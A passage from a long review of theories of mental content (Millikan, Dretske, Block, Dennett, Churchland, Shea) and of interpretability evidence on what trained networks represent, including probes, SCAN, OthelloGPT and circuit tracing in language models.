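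Ruth Millikan's version, from 1984, concentrates on the *consumer*, the part of a system that uses the representation. Honeybees that have found nectar dance in the hive, and other bees use the dance to find it. In Shea's example, two seconds of vertical waggling sends them 400 metres in the direction of the sun. Flying there helped the bees' ancestors only when there was nectar at that spot, so the dance means that nectar is 400 metres away in that direction. The dance has this meaning however often the bees succeed, just as the function of sperm is to fertilise eggs even though very few do.

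David Papineau applied a similar rule to beliefs. On his account, the content of a belief is roughly the condition under which the actions it leads to would satisfy the person's desires. Suppose someone who wants to read new messages opens her inbox when her laptop makes a sound. Opening it will satisfy her desire if a new message has arrived, so that is the content of her belief.

The standard hard case is the frog, which flicks its tongue at passing flies but also at small dark pellets that an experimenter moves past it. The same cells in its visual system respond to both.

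| Proposed content | Reason | Is the frog wrong about the pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| food | snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught food | yes |
| a small, dark, moving thing | this is what the visual system has the function of responding to | no |

Millikan holds that the frog's cells represent food. Karen Neander argued that they represent a small, dark, moving thing, which is closer to how neuroscientists describe what such cells detect. On her view a frog can still be mistaken, for example if its cells are damaged and respond to something large and pale. Fodor thought that appealing to natural selection could not settle which description is right. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all the small, dark, moving things were food, so selection for catching food was also selection for catching small, dark, moving things.

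Millikan's answer explains why snapping is useful, and Neander's explains how the frog does it. Perhaps no further fact about frogs favours either answer, since a frog may be too simple to distinguish food from small dark things. But people do distinguish them, and a theory of human thought has to explain how. Millikan's consumers may also be hard to find in a brain. Shea points out that signals run forwards, backwards and sideways between brain areas, so often no single part takes in the representations and produces the behaviour.

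### Learning as selection

Natural selection cannot have produced a brain state for recognising telephones, but learning might have, because it also keeps some things and discards others according to their effects. In an example based on Dretske's 1988 theory, a light comes on whenever there is a peanut on an animal's right. The animal reaches to the right, gets the peanut and becomes more likely to reach that way when it next sees the light. The inner state that the light causes now controls the reaching because it indicated a peanut on the right. Dretske concludes that the state has acquired the function of indicating this, which gives it its content.

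Backpropagation calculates a correction to each weight instead of trying out variants and keeping the best, as evolution does. But the final weights are still there because of how earlier versions affected the error. Shea holds that several processes of this kind can ground content, and that learning need not resemble natural selection in detail.

Millikan also allows learned states to inherit functions from the mechanisms that produce them. Babies probably have an evolved mechanism for recognising individual people by their faces. When a baby learns his father's face, the new state acquires the function of tracking his father. This account works less well for general-purpose learning. Someone who learns to recognise the song of a loon, a diving bird, may be using a mechanism whose function is only to find patterns in sensory input. That function does not determine whether the new state is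 about loons, one particular loon or a sequence of sounds.

### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of him. This Swampman walks home and greets Davidson's friends. He has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on teleosemantic theories none of his states is about anything, and he has no thought about Paris even when he says "Paris is in France". *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of naturalistic philosophers, which found that this case was their most important reason for rejecting teleosemantics.

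Millikan replies that our generalisations about people hold because people share a history, which Swampman lacks. But Shea observes that predictions about Swampman would come true, so he must share some *present* property with people that makes the predictions come true. Shea's better defence is that content explains why behaviour succeeds, and when Swampman first appears, nothing yet makes some of his behaviour count as success and some as failure. This defence works only for a short time, because Swampman soon starts to learn from the results of what he does, as Dretske's animal did. The case is therefore a stronger objection to requiring an evolutionary history than to requiring any history at all.

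### Reasoning with a concept

Swampman reasons exactly as Davidson does, and some philosophers think that a thought's role in reasoning gives it its content. In *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, Block (1997) defines *conceptual role* theories as those on which a representation's meaning is its role in perception, thought and decisions. This role includes the effects the representation would have in other circumstances as well as those it actually has. Block (1986) had recommended the approach to cognitive science in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*.

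Conceptual role semantics works best for words such as "and". Suppose that someone who accepts "A ★ B" is ready to infer A and to infer B, and someone who accepts both A and B is ready to infer "A ★ B". "★" then seems to need nothing more to mean "and".

"Dog" is more difficult. People infer from "that is a dog" that it is an animal, that it can probably bark and that it might bite. According to *holism*, all these inferences contribute to the meaning, so a child who finds out that dogs can bite changes what she means by "dog" and by every word whose role involves dogs. It seems to follow that two people who disagree about dogs mean different things by "dog", and so do not really disagree. Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that holism would make communication and language learning impossible.

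One reply is that only some inferences determine a concept's content, such as the one from "dog" to "animal". Shea reports that, for most concepts, nobody has found a set of inferences that everyone with the concept makes and that distinguishes it from every other concept. A defender could instead accept that no two people mean exactly the same thing and say that similar meanings are enough for communication. That reply requires a way to measure how similar two whole systems of concepts are.

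The other main objection is that inner role doesn't settle what a thought refers to. Putnam's Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth make the same inferences about different liquids, and Hinton's family-tree facts fitted the English and Italian families equally well. Block answered with a two-factor theory, in which a thought's inner role supplies its narrow content and its connection with the world supplies its wide content. Fodor and Lepore asked what would make the two factors match. Nothing in the theory seems to prevent a thought from having the inner role of a thought about the number four while being true only if water is wet.

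### Content without inner sentences

Daniel Dennett bases his account of content on how we predict people's behaviour from what they want and believe, a method he calls the *intentional stance*. In an example of Shea's, someone arranges to meet a colleague at a café in Canberra in three months, and can use this method to predict where the colleague will be at 10 a.m. on 1 July. Nobody could make that prediction by calculating what all the particles in the colleague's body will do. On Dennett's view, to have beliefs is to behave in ways that the method reliably predicts, and their content is whatever the best interpretation assigns. He adds that the patterns in the behaviour are real whether or not anyone notices them.

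This theory does not require a separate brain state for each belief. It also easily handles cases like the frog, because if two interpretations predict equally well, there may be no fact about which is right.

Block devised a hard case for such views in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible stage of a conversation up to a certain length. It only looks up replies. We could predict its conversation very well by taking the intentional stance, but few people would say that it believes anything. Dennett can answer that no such list would fit into the universe. But as with the nation of China, Block only needs the machine to be possible in principle.

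Shea wants more than Dennett offers because scientists have often found inner states that carry content and affect one another. Where such states exist, they help to explain how the behaviour comes about, as well as what it will be.

### When an inner map is used as a map

*Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* gives the example of contour lines on a map, which are closer together where the ground is steeper. A relation between marks on paper represents a relation between places. Structural theories apply the same idea to inner states, whose relations to one another may match relations in the world.

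The system has to *use* the match, because a match alone proves very little. We can match any seven objects to any seven towns if we can choose which relations between the objects count, just as Putnam could match a rock to any table of states.

Shea's theory, which he calls *varitel semantics*, adds this requirement by combining two ideas. A *task function* is an outcome that a system produces in a range of circumstances and that some process has stabilised. The process may be natural selection, learning from feedback or the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive. An *exploitable relation* is a correlation or structural match between inner states and the world that the system can use. A state's content comes from the relation that explains how the system performs its task.

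Cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in particular places. Suppose a maze has two routes from A to some food at D. One goes through B and C, and the other through E, F and G. Each place has its own cell, and before the rat moves, activity can run from cell to cell:

```
a → b → c → d
a → e → f → g → d
```

If the rat takes whichever route has the shorter sequence, it is using these cells as a map. The order of firing affects which way it goes, and the order of the places on the ground determines how soon it reaches the food. If someone rewired the brain so that activity jumped from e straight to d, the rat would set off through E and walk farther. The cells' positions in the brain might happen to match the layout of some town, but they would not represent the town, because nothing in the rat responds to those positions.

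Bee dances match the landscape too, since a longer waggle means a greater distance. But a bee can follow one dance without comparing it with any other, so the dances could guide bees to nectar without being used as a map.

Shea's approach also helps with horses and cows. If H enables a groom to find and feed the horses, its correlation with horses explains the groom's success, rather than its correlation with cows on dark nights. Shea does not apply the theory to beliefs, desires or conscious states, which he thinks raise further problems. Frances Egan, in a comment on *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, doubts that informational or teleological theories can deliver content as precise as people usually assume. H's correlation with horses and its correlation with animals that need hay explain the groom's success equally well, so some indeterminacy remains even here.

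### Churchland's state spaces

In 1986 Paul Churchland proposed *state-space semantics*, a structural theory for neural networks. On this theory, the meaning of a pattern of activity depends on its position in the network's state space, which has one dimension for each hidden unit.

Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes one of Churchland's favourite examples, a network that Garrison Cottrell trained on 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 photographs without faces. In the trained network, the points for faces lay in one region and the points for other scenes lay in another. The face region was divided into areas for men and women, and each person had a smaller area within one of these. Points midway between the typical man and the typical woman corresponded to faces whose sex was hard to tell. The network always distinguished faces from other scenes in entirely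 new pictures, and got the person's sex right about 80 per cent of the time.

Fodor and Lepore asked when two people have the *same* space. If a point's position gives its meaning, points in two people's spaces can have the same meaning only if the dimensions of those spaces do too. Fodor and Lepore wrote that this is "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again". No two brains have the same number of neurons with the same connections, so the theory seemed to imply that no two people ever share a concept.

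Churchland answered in 1998 that a point gets its content from its position relative to the other meaningful points and from its causal relations with the surroundings, so the dimensions do not matter. This view is close to a conceptual role theory, with distances in place of inferences. Like other versions of that theory, it needs a way to compare whole systems.

### Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks

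Aarre Laakso and Cottrell compare networks by the distances between each network's activation points, in *How Can I Know What You Think?* (1998) and a longer paper of 2000. Calvo Garzón (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, repeats a small example of theirs. A network with one hidden unit represents three things, A, B and C, by the activations 0, 50 and 100. A network with two hidden units represents them by (0, 0), (30, 30) and (80, 0).

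| Pair | Distance with one hidden unit | Distance with two hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 42 |
| A and C | 100 | 80 |
| B and C | 50 | 58 |

The two columns of distances can be compared, though the points themselves cannot because they have different numbers of coordinates. The correlation between the columns is 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. Rotating, reflecting or enlarging either space would not change this figure.

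Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They used four input codes, which they compared to the senses of different species. Three of the codes recorded how much light a sample reflected at each of twelve wavelengths. The fourth gave each sample only a serial number, in an order that grouped the samples by colour. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units and used a fuller wavelength code alongside the serial numbers. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task.

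| Hidden layers compared | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Same input code, different starting weights | above 0.87 |
| Different wavelength codes | above 0.8 |
| Same input code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Wavelength code and serial numbers, second experiment | about 0.3 |

Townsend reports correlations above 0.9 for networks with the same code in the 2000 paper, and got similar results when repeating the experiments. Distances between the inputs correlated only weakly with distances in the hidden layers (0.23 for the wavelength code in the second experiment), so the networks had not simply copied their inputs.

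These results answer the objection about dimensions, since networks with three and ten hidden units arranged the colours in nearly the same way. The evidence about different "species" is weaker because the three wavelength codes were already alike before training, with correlations from about 0.6 to almost 1. When the codes were really different, the correlation between the networks' arrangements fell to about 0.3, although both kinds of network had learned the same five categories. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the likely cause.

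Townsend found a further problem when comparing networks that recognised people from photographs. For networks with 5 to 25 hidden units, the overall correlations between networks were 0.83 for one collection of photographs and 0.74 for another. But when Townsend compared only the average point for each person, the correlation was 0.07 in both collections. The overall correlations were probably high because any successful network puts photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people further apart. Two networks can therefore have a high overall correlation even if the people placed close together in one are unrelated to those placed close together in the other. With 80 hidden units, the correlations between the average points were above 0.8. In Townsend's own colour networks, the arrangement was consistent across networks and matched human judgements of which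 colours are alike.

Calvo Garzón objects that even a perfect match between two networks does not settle what their states refer to. The objection draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Calvo Garzón imagines one network trained on sentences about white rabbits and white cats, and another trained on sentences about 99 per cent of a white rabbit and 99 per cent of a white cat. "White" would be related to the animal words in the same way in both networks, so both should match a network trained on the foreign language. Churchland's causal relations do not obviously help, since wherever there is a rabbit there is also 99 per cent of one.

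Laakso and Cottrell's method also relies on facts about the world outside the networks. To compare two networks, they first have to know which points in each network came from the same colour samples. The distances between points would not by themselves show that either network had anything to do with colour.

### From colour patches to large models

Neuroscientists now use a similar method, *representational similarity analysis*, to compare brains with one another and with artificial networks. According to MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, researchers measure how much the responses to each pair of stimuli differ and put the results in a table. They can then compare a brain region's table with a model's, even though the model is made of numbers rather than neurons.

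In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared language models with models trained on images. They gave the language models captions and the image models the matching pictures, then measured how far each item's nearest neighbours were the same in both. The overlap was greater for more capable language models, and they proposed that models are converging on a shared representation of the world. The highest overlap was only about 0.16, where 1 is complete agreement, and they left open whether this counts as strong.

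High scores can also mislead. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers using similarity analysis have drawn mistaken conclusions about how systems work. If every horse in a set of test pictures stands on grass and every car on a road, a network that responds to horses and one that responds to grass may produce much the same distances. This is the disjunction problem again. Telling the two networks apart would require different pictures, such as horses on roads. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, add that comparing distances pair by pair can miss the overall shape of a space. They propose using topology, which can detect features such as loops.

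### What a network would need

The theories set different conditions for a state of an artificial network to be about horses:

| Theory | What the network would need |
|---|---|
| Informational | A state that horses reliably cause, with any other causes depending on that link |
| Teleosemantic | A state that training or selection preserved because of its connection with horses |
| Conceptual role | A state that leads to and from others as the concept *horse* does, for example to *animal* |
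| Interpretive | Behaviour that people predict best by crediting the network with beliefs about horses |
| State-space | A point whose distances from other points match those in other systems that represent horses, and which has suitable causal links with horses |
| Shea's combination | A correlation or structural match with horses that explains how the network succeeds at a task that training has stabilised |

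## 2018 to 2026: what has been found inside trained networks

Before applying any theory of content to a trained network, one has to find a state inside it that might have content. In Hinton's family-tree network, this meant looking at six hidden units. A current language model has billions of weights, and nobody decides in advance what each one is for.

### From text to vectors and back

Most language models are *transformers*, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a learned vector of perhaps several thousand numbers for each one. The vectors then pass through dozens of layers. In each layer, *attention heads* move information between positions. For a given token, a head scores that token and every earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, and adds information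 from those tokens to the vector in those proportions. A small network of hidden units then processes each position separately and adds its result. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a learned vector for each token in its vocabulary, and converts the results into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, backpropagation adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable.

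### Reading a vector and changing it

Researchers search these vectors with *probes*, small models that they train to read a property off a network's internal activity. A *linear probe* computes

p = softmax(Wx),

where x is the vector at some layer and W has one row of weights for each possible answer. Multiplying x by a row gives that answer's score. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results add up to 1.

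Suppose x is (2, 0.5), and a probe for one square of a game board has the rows (1, 0) for "black", (−1, 0) for "white" and (0, 2) for "empty". The scores are 2, −2 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.72, 0.01 and 0.27, and the probe classifies the square as "black".

A probe might learn the task itself instead of finding an answer the network had worked out. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. They gave each word a random label and trained probes to recover the labels, which the language model could not have encoded. A probe with a hidden layer identified parts of speech about 97 per cent of the time, but also got about 93 per cent of the random labels right. A linear probe did equally well on parts of speech but got only about 71 per cent of the random labels right, so its accuracy on parts of speech is better evidence about the model.

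A probe may also score well because simple features of the input predict the answer. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares a probe's score with a *floor*, the score one can reach from those simple features, and a *ceiling*, the best score that the whole input allows. If the floor is 0.6 and the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.8 is halfway between them.

Even a good probe shows only that the information is present. The rest of the network may ignore it, as happened with some neurons in Fitzpatrick's simulated agents. Researchers therefore also use *interventions*, in which they change a vector and check whether the output changes as expected. In the example above, changing x to (−2, 0.5) makes the probe output "white". If the network uses this information, its later layers should now produce moves that suit a white disc.

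### "Jump" and "jump twice"

The first line of evidence concerns Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that networks without structured symbols have no reason to be systematic. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, which appeared at a conference in 2018, tested the claim on recurrent networks. Their test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands, which the network must translate into actions:

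```
jump                                JUMP
jump left                           LTURN JUMP
jump opposite left and walk thrice  LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK
```

They tried 180 versions of their networks and held back different commands for testing.

| Commands held back for the test | Best average score |
|---|---|
| a random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| those that need more actions than any in training | 20.8% |
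| all combinations with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| all combinations with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last test, the networks had seen "jump" on its own many times, as well as "run twice" and "walk twice", but almost never produced the right actions for "jump twice". They did better with "turn left" because other commands they had seen, such as "walk left", include the same action. Even so, one network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left". The networks look like the tourist with a very good phrase book. Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, found that SCAN does not always measure the kind of generalisation it was meant to, and that networks that do well on it may fail when they have to translate the actions back into commands.

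In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) changed the training instead of the network. They gave a small, standard transformer 100,000 short tasks, each with its own rules for what invented words meant. The network could succeed only by working out the rules from a few examples and combining them. It then got 99.8 per cent of the "jump" combinations right, while the same kind of transformer with ordinary training got fewer than 1 per cent. On a similar task with invented words and coloured circles, its answers followed the rules 82 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for people. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, but this is less impressive because its training included such mistakes at roughly the human rate.

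It failed every SCAN command that needed more actions than those in training. A 2025 position paper, *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, argued that networks of this kind are compositional only within a narrow range of tasks. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues got a large language model to handle more than 99 per cent of SCAN's longer commands correctly by prompting it to break each one into parts, though they had shown it how to do so.

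### A pattern with interchangeable words

Scores cannot show how a network reaches its answers. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked inside Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, as it completed patterns such as this one:

```
cat map cat
sun pen sun
leg box ...
```

The next word should be "leg", because each line has the form ABA. If the form were ABB, it would be "box". The words came at random from the model's vocabulary, so familiar word combinations were no help, but the model was right 95 per cent of the time. Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence:

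1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, mark the third word of each example as a repeat of the first word (role A) or of the second (role B).
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, use these marks to predict which role comes next.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the word that has this role in the last line.

To test the first two steps, they used a second prompt with the lines "map cat cat", "pen sun sun" and "box leg". The third word of each complete line is the same as before, but its role is now B. The correct answer is still "leg". When they copied the outputs of the relevant heads from this prompt into the first one, the model shifted towards "box", which was wrong for both prompts, so the copied activity must have carried the role rather than the answer. Switching off the heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the correct word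 to zero, but switching off other heads in the same layers had little effect until almost all of them were off.

The roles were not completely abstract, since the outputs of the first two groups also kept some trace of the particular words.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to find out where such roles come from. They averaged the network's vectors at the third word over many ABA examples to get e_A, and over many ABB examples to get e_B. They then changed the vector z in a new ABA example to

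z − e_A + e_B

in every layer, and counted how often the answer switched to the one for ABB. With 200 training examples, it almost never switched. With 100,000, it always did. With only 100 different words and two patterns to learn, the answer switched 5 per cent of the time, but with ten patterns it switched 95 per cent of the time.

In another test, every word in training appeared only as an A or only as a B. The networks still got nearly all ordinary test items right, but the intervention hardly ever worked. The networks had apparently learned which words went in which place. When the words were swapped, the networks with a small vocabulary failed.

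A plain network without attention heads developed roles just as reliably, so the variety of the training data mattered more than the network's design. However, the small transformers reproduced only the first of Llama's three steps and applied the pattern differently.

Programs also need to keep track of which value belongs to which name, which is called variable binding. If the jam is in box Q and the tea is in box Z, a classical program would find the jam's box by looking up "jam". Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2023 that language models bind a thing to its attribute by attaching the same abstract marker to both. According to *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), models combine several methods rather than relying on one, such as looking up the name and using its position in the list (jam came first, so choose the first box). *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive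 Covariances* (2026) separates the parts of attention that deal with order from those that deal with names.

### Smolensky's sums in a language model

Smolensky had designed the vectors for his tensor products of fillers and roles himself. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper that Smolensky co-wrote, ask whether ordinary networks learn something similar. They approximated a model's vectors with the formula

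W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where each f is a word or number, each r is its role, and W and b stretch and shift the result.

They tested OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS on arithmetic, syllogisms, short computer programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. They replaced its vectors for each problem, in every layer, with those from the formula. The model's accuracy stayed within about 2.4 percentage points of its original level on every task.

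They could also change a single part. Starting from "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the product for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS then behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of change, the model gave the expected answer 90 per cent of the time.

Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected that a network with separate features for John-as-agent and John-as-patient could have one without the other. McCoy and colleagues therefore left out some pairs of words and roles when fitting the formula. The formula still predicted the vectors for those pairs well, except in arithmetic, so the model must build most of these pairs in a regular way.

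The researchers had to choose the roles before fitting the formula. The formula describes how the model's representations are organised, but not how the model produces these vectors, which it may do without multiplying anything by a role.

### Implementation, more or less

Yang and colleagues think their findings partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the network learned to reason abstractly by developing a form of symbol processing. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that if networks without built-in symbols can combine ideas much as people do, this ability is no longer good evidence that human thought uses symbols. They still use symbolic systems to describe the problems minds have to solve, and point out that networks learn from data such systems have produced, including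 language and computer code.

Both conclusions may be right about different claims. People's systematic behaviour does not show that they have inner symbols of the kind Fodor described. Whether a particular network has such symbols depends on what is inside it, and on that question the evidence favours Fodor and Pylyshyn more than most connectionists expected in 1988.

Subtracting the contribution of the word "polite" from GPT-OSS's vectors and adding another changes what the model does in a predictable way, so the later layers respond to the part as well as the whole. Fodor and McLaughlin would object that the word is not literally present in the vectors, and so cannot have effects of its own, because its contribution is spread over all the numbers. But it seems arbitrary to deny that the contribution is a part of the vector just because no single group of units holds it.

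McCoy and colleagues think that networks only approximate a symbol system. They trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from the vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer, and it reconstructed 71 per cent of them exactly. When they gave it the formula's version of the same vectors, it reconstructed 96 per cent, although it had not been trained on such vectors. The model's own vectors seem to be imprecise versions of the same structure.

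A classical theorist could reply that every physical computer is a little noisy. This is a good reply unless the imprecision helps the model use what it has learned about particular words, in which case a purely symbolic theory leaves out part of how the model works. Yang and colleagues suggest that the leftover traces of words may explain why models, like people solving the card puzzle, reason better about some subjects than others.

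Fodor and Pylyshyn also demanded an explanation of why a mind *has* to be systematic. Li and Webb's results suggest that it doesn't have to be. The same network design learned an unsystematic solution from repetitive data and a systematic one from varied data. This supports Aizawa's point that neither kind of theory explains systematicity without extra assumptions, and it gives connectionists an explanation in terms of learning.

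### A network that predicts Othello moves

The second line of evidence is about whether a network keeps track of the world its data describe. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a row of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the player flips the trapped discs to their own colour. Every move must flip at least one disc.

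Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict the next move in 20 million random but legal games of Othello. Its input was only lists of moves, such as "D3", with no information about the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. They trained another version after removing all games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible. Its predictions were still illegal only 0.02 per cent of the time, so the network had not simply memorised games.

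They then trained probes to read off whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time.

| Network | Lowest error, linear probe | Lowest error, probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The researchers then changed the network's activations until the probe's output indicated a different disc on one square. The network's predicted moves contained about 0.1 errors per position for the new board, compared with about 2.7 if the change had had no effect. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game could reach.

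Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black. The linear probes had been trained to detect colour, and their poor scores had suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated way. Let m be 1 for the mover's own disc and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. No weighted sum of m and t distinguishes the two colours, so a linear probe for colour fails even if m and t are both easy to read.

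Later studies confirmed the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found the same encoding even in a network with one layer. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), a linear probe was right 99.4 per cent of the time. After the researchers erased the directions it used, a new probe did no better than chance, which suggests that the network has no second copy of the board that a linear probe could read.

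Garg calculated a baseline by guessing each disc's colour from who had placed it, ignoring all flips. This was right 80 per cent of the time, and a linear probe for colour did worse. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline was right 81 per cent of the time and the probe 99 per cent, so the network must be tracking the flips. It may do so through many narrow rules about particular squares, as concluded in a 2024 analysis on the forum LessWrong, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*.

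### Places, dates and programs

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark applied this approach to real places in 2023. They gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of tens of thousands of places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model explained about 91 per cent of the variation. They also had some success predicting the dates of historical figures, works of art and news headlines.

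However, a place's name can hint at its location. A place whose name ends in "-ville" is more likely to be in France or the United States than in China. Garg found that short strings of letters from the names alone explained 61 per cent of the variation in location for places worldwide and 46 per cent for places in the United States. The published probes still explained 63 to 77 per cent of the variation that the letters did not. But for places within New York City, the probes scored within or below the range that the letters could explain. The model seems to encode a rough map of the world, but these probes give no good evidence that it encodes the layout of a city.

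In work published in 2024, Charles Jin and Martin Rinard trained a transformer on programs that steer a robot around a small grid. Each program came with examples of the grid before and after it ran. The training text left out the robot's positions in between, but a probe could recover information about them from the model's activity, and it became more accurate as training went on.

The probe might have derived the robot's movements from a record of the program's words. To test this, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings, so that "turn right", for example, stood for a different action. The words fitted the new meanings as well as the old, like Hofstadter's hyphens. If the model had stored only the words, a probe should have recovered the robot's states equally well under both sets of meanings, but it did significantly worse with the new ones. Something in the model therefore matched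 the original meanings better, presumably because the grids in its training data followed them.

In 2026, McCoy and colleagues intervened in a much larger model, GPT-OSS. They altered its vectors for short Python programs to change which function the program called or which variable it used, and the model gave the altered program's output at least 95 per cent of the time.

### "Small" in three languages

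In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers used *circuit tracing*, which involves replacing parts of the model with a substitute made of *features* and tracing how those features affect one another. Each feature is active for something people can usually recognise, such as Texas or smallness.

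When the model was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, many of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and other features then selected the language of the answer. Replacing the features for opposites with those for synonyms made the model give a word like "little" in each language. In another test, the model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and swapping them for features for California changed the answer to "Sacramento".

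These cases are impressive, but they were selected. The substitute gave the same next token as the real model only about half the time, and the researchers got a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes related evidence from other models. Successive generations have a growing share of neurons that respond in several languages, and switching these off does disproportionately more harm than switching off neurons that respond in only one.

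### Good directions from an impossible map

A model can also predict well without coherently representing what it predicts. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always gave a legal next turn, and a probe usually identified the current junction, with about 91 per cent accuracy in the model trained on shortest routes.

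The researchers then tested whether the models treated junctions consistently. If two routes lead to the same junction and the taxi has the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. The model trained on shortest routes met this standard only about one time in ten. The map the researchers drew from its routes contained streets that do not exist and flyovers across other streets. Forcing the taxi to make detours at 1 per cent of the turns reduced the share of valid routes from nearly all to about two thirds.

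This result is a reason for caution about probes, because a probe's reading can be accurate at each position even if the readings do not fit together. But it does not show that such models never learn a coherent world. The model trained on random journeys did much better, and an Othello network trained on random games also did much better than one trained on championship games. As in Li and Webb's experiments, varied data seem to produce the more general solution.

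In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of simulated planets, and it predicted their positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. This should have been enough for a model that had learned Newton's law of gravity. Instead, the forces it predicted fitted a strange formula, which changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

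Orbits can be predicted using Newton's law of gravitation or the ellipses Kepler described decades earlier. In early 2026 Ziming Liu and colleagues reported that a transformer could learn either approach when it was trained to predict continuous positions, with noise added during training. The network fitted ellipses when its input included positions from far back along the orbit, and it developed internal states that matched Newtonian forces when its input included only the last few positions. The earlier failure therefore reflects that training set-up more than transformers in general, but it still shows that accurate prediction is poor evidence for any particular inner model.

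### From vehicle to content

If a probe and an intervention both succeed, researchers have found a vehicle that carries information and is used by the network. On the Brains Blog, the philosopher Fintan Mallory treats what the vehicles are as one of the first questions to ask about representation in such networks. The Othello network also largely meets Shea's conditions for content. Its states correlate with the board, the correlation helps to explain why its moves are legal, and training preserved the weights because they produced legal moves. On Shea's theory, the states can also misrepresent the board, for example when an intervention makes the network predict moves for a board that does not match the game.

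But researchers choose a probe's labels before they train it, so the probe cannot show that those labels describe what the network represents. Given the same activity, a linear probe reads "mine" and a probe with a hidden layer reads "black". The linear result favours "mine", because later layers can use a linear property more directly, but this is an argument about how the network works, similar to Neander's argument about the frog. A follower of Millikan would ask what the state helps the network to do, and might answer that it represents which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues' 2025 experiments give this answer some support. When they trained an Othello network to output the whole board, it sometimes got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

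*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats the squares and the owners of the discs as separate elements that combine in the network's encoding of the board. Such detail rules out more interpretations of the network's states, but not those with the same structure as Othello, such as a game played with marbles instead of discs. The training games do not help to choose between these interpretations, because a program generated them at random, without physical discs or boards. If content requires a causal link with the things represented, the network's states are at most about that program's records.

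## 2020 to 2026: whether language models' words and states refer

The Othello network had never seen a board, and a language model that learns only from text has never seen a city. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that such a model cannot learn what words mean, however much text it processes. ("NLU" is short for natural language understanding.)

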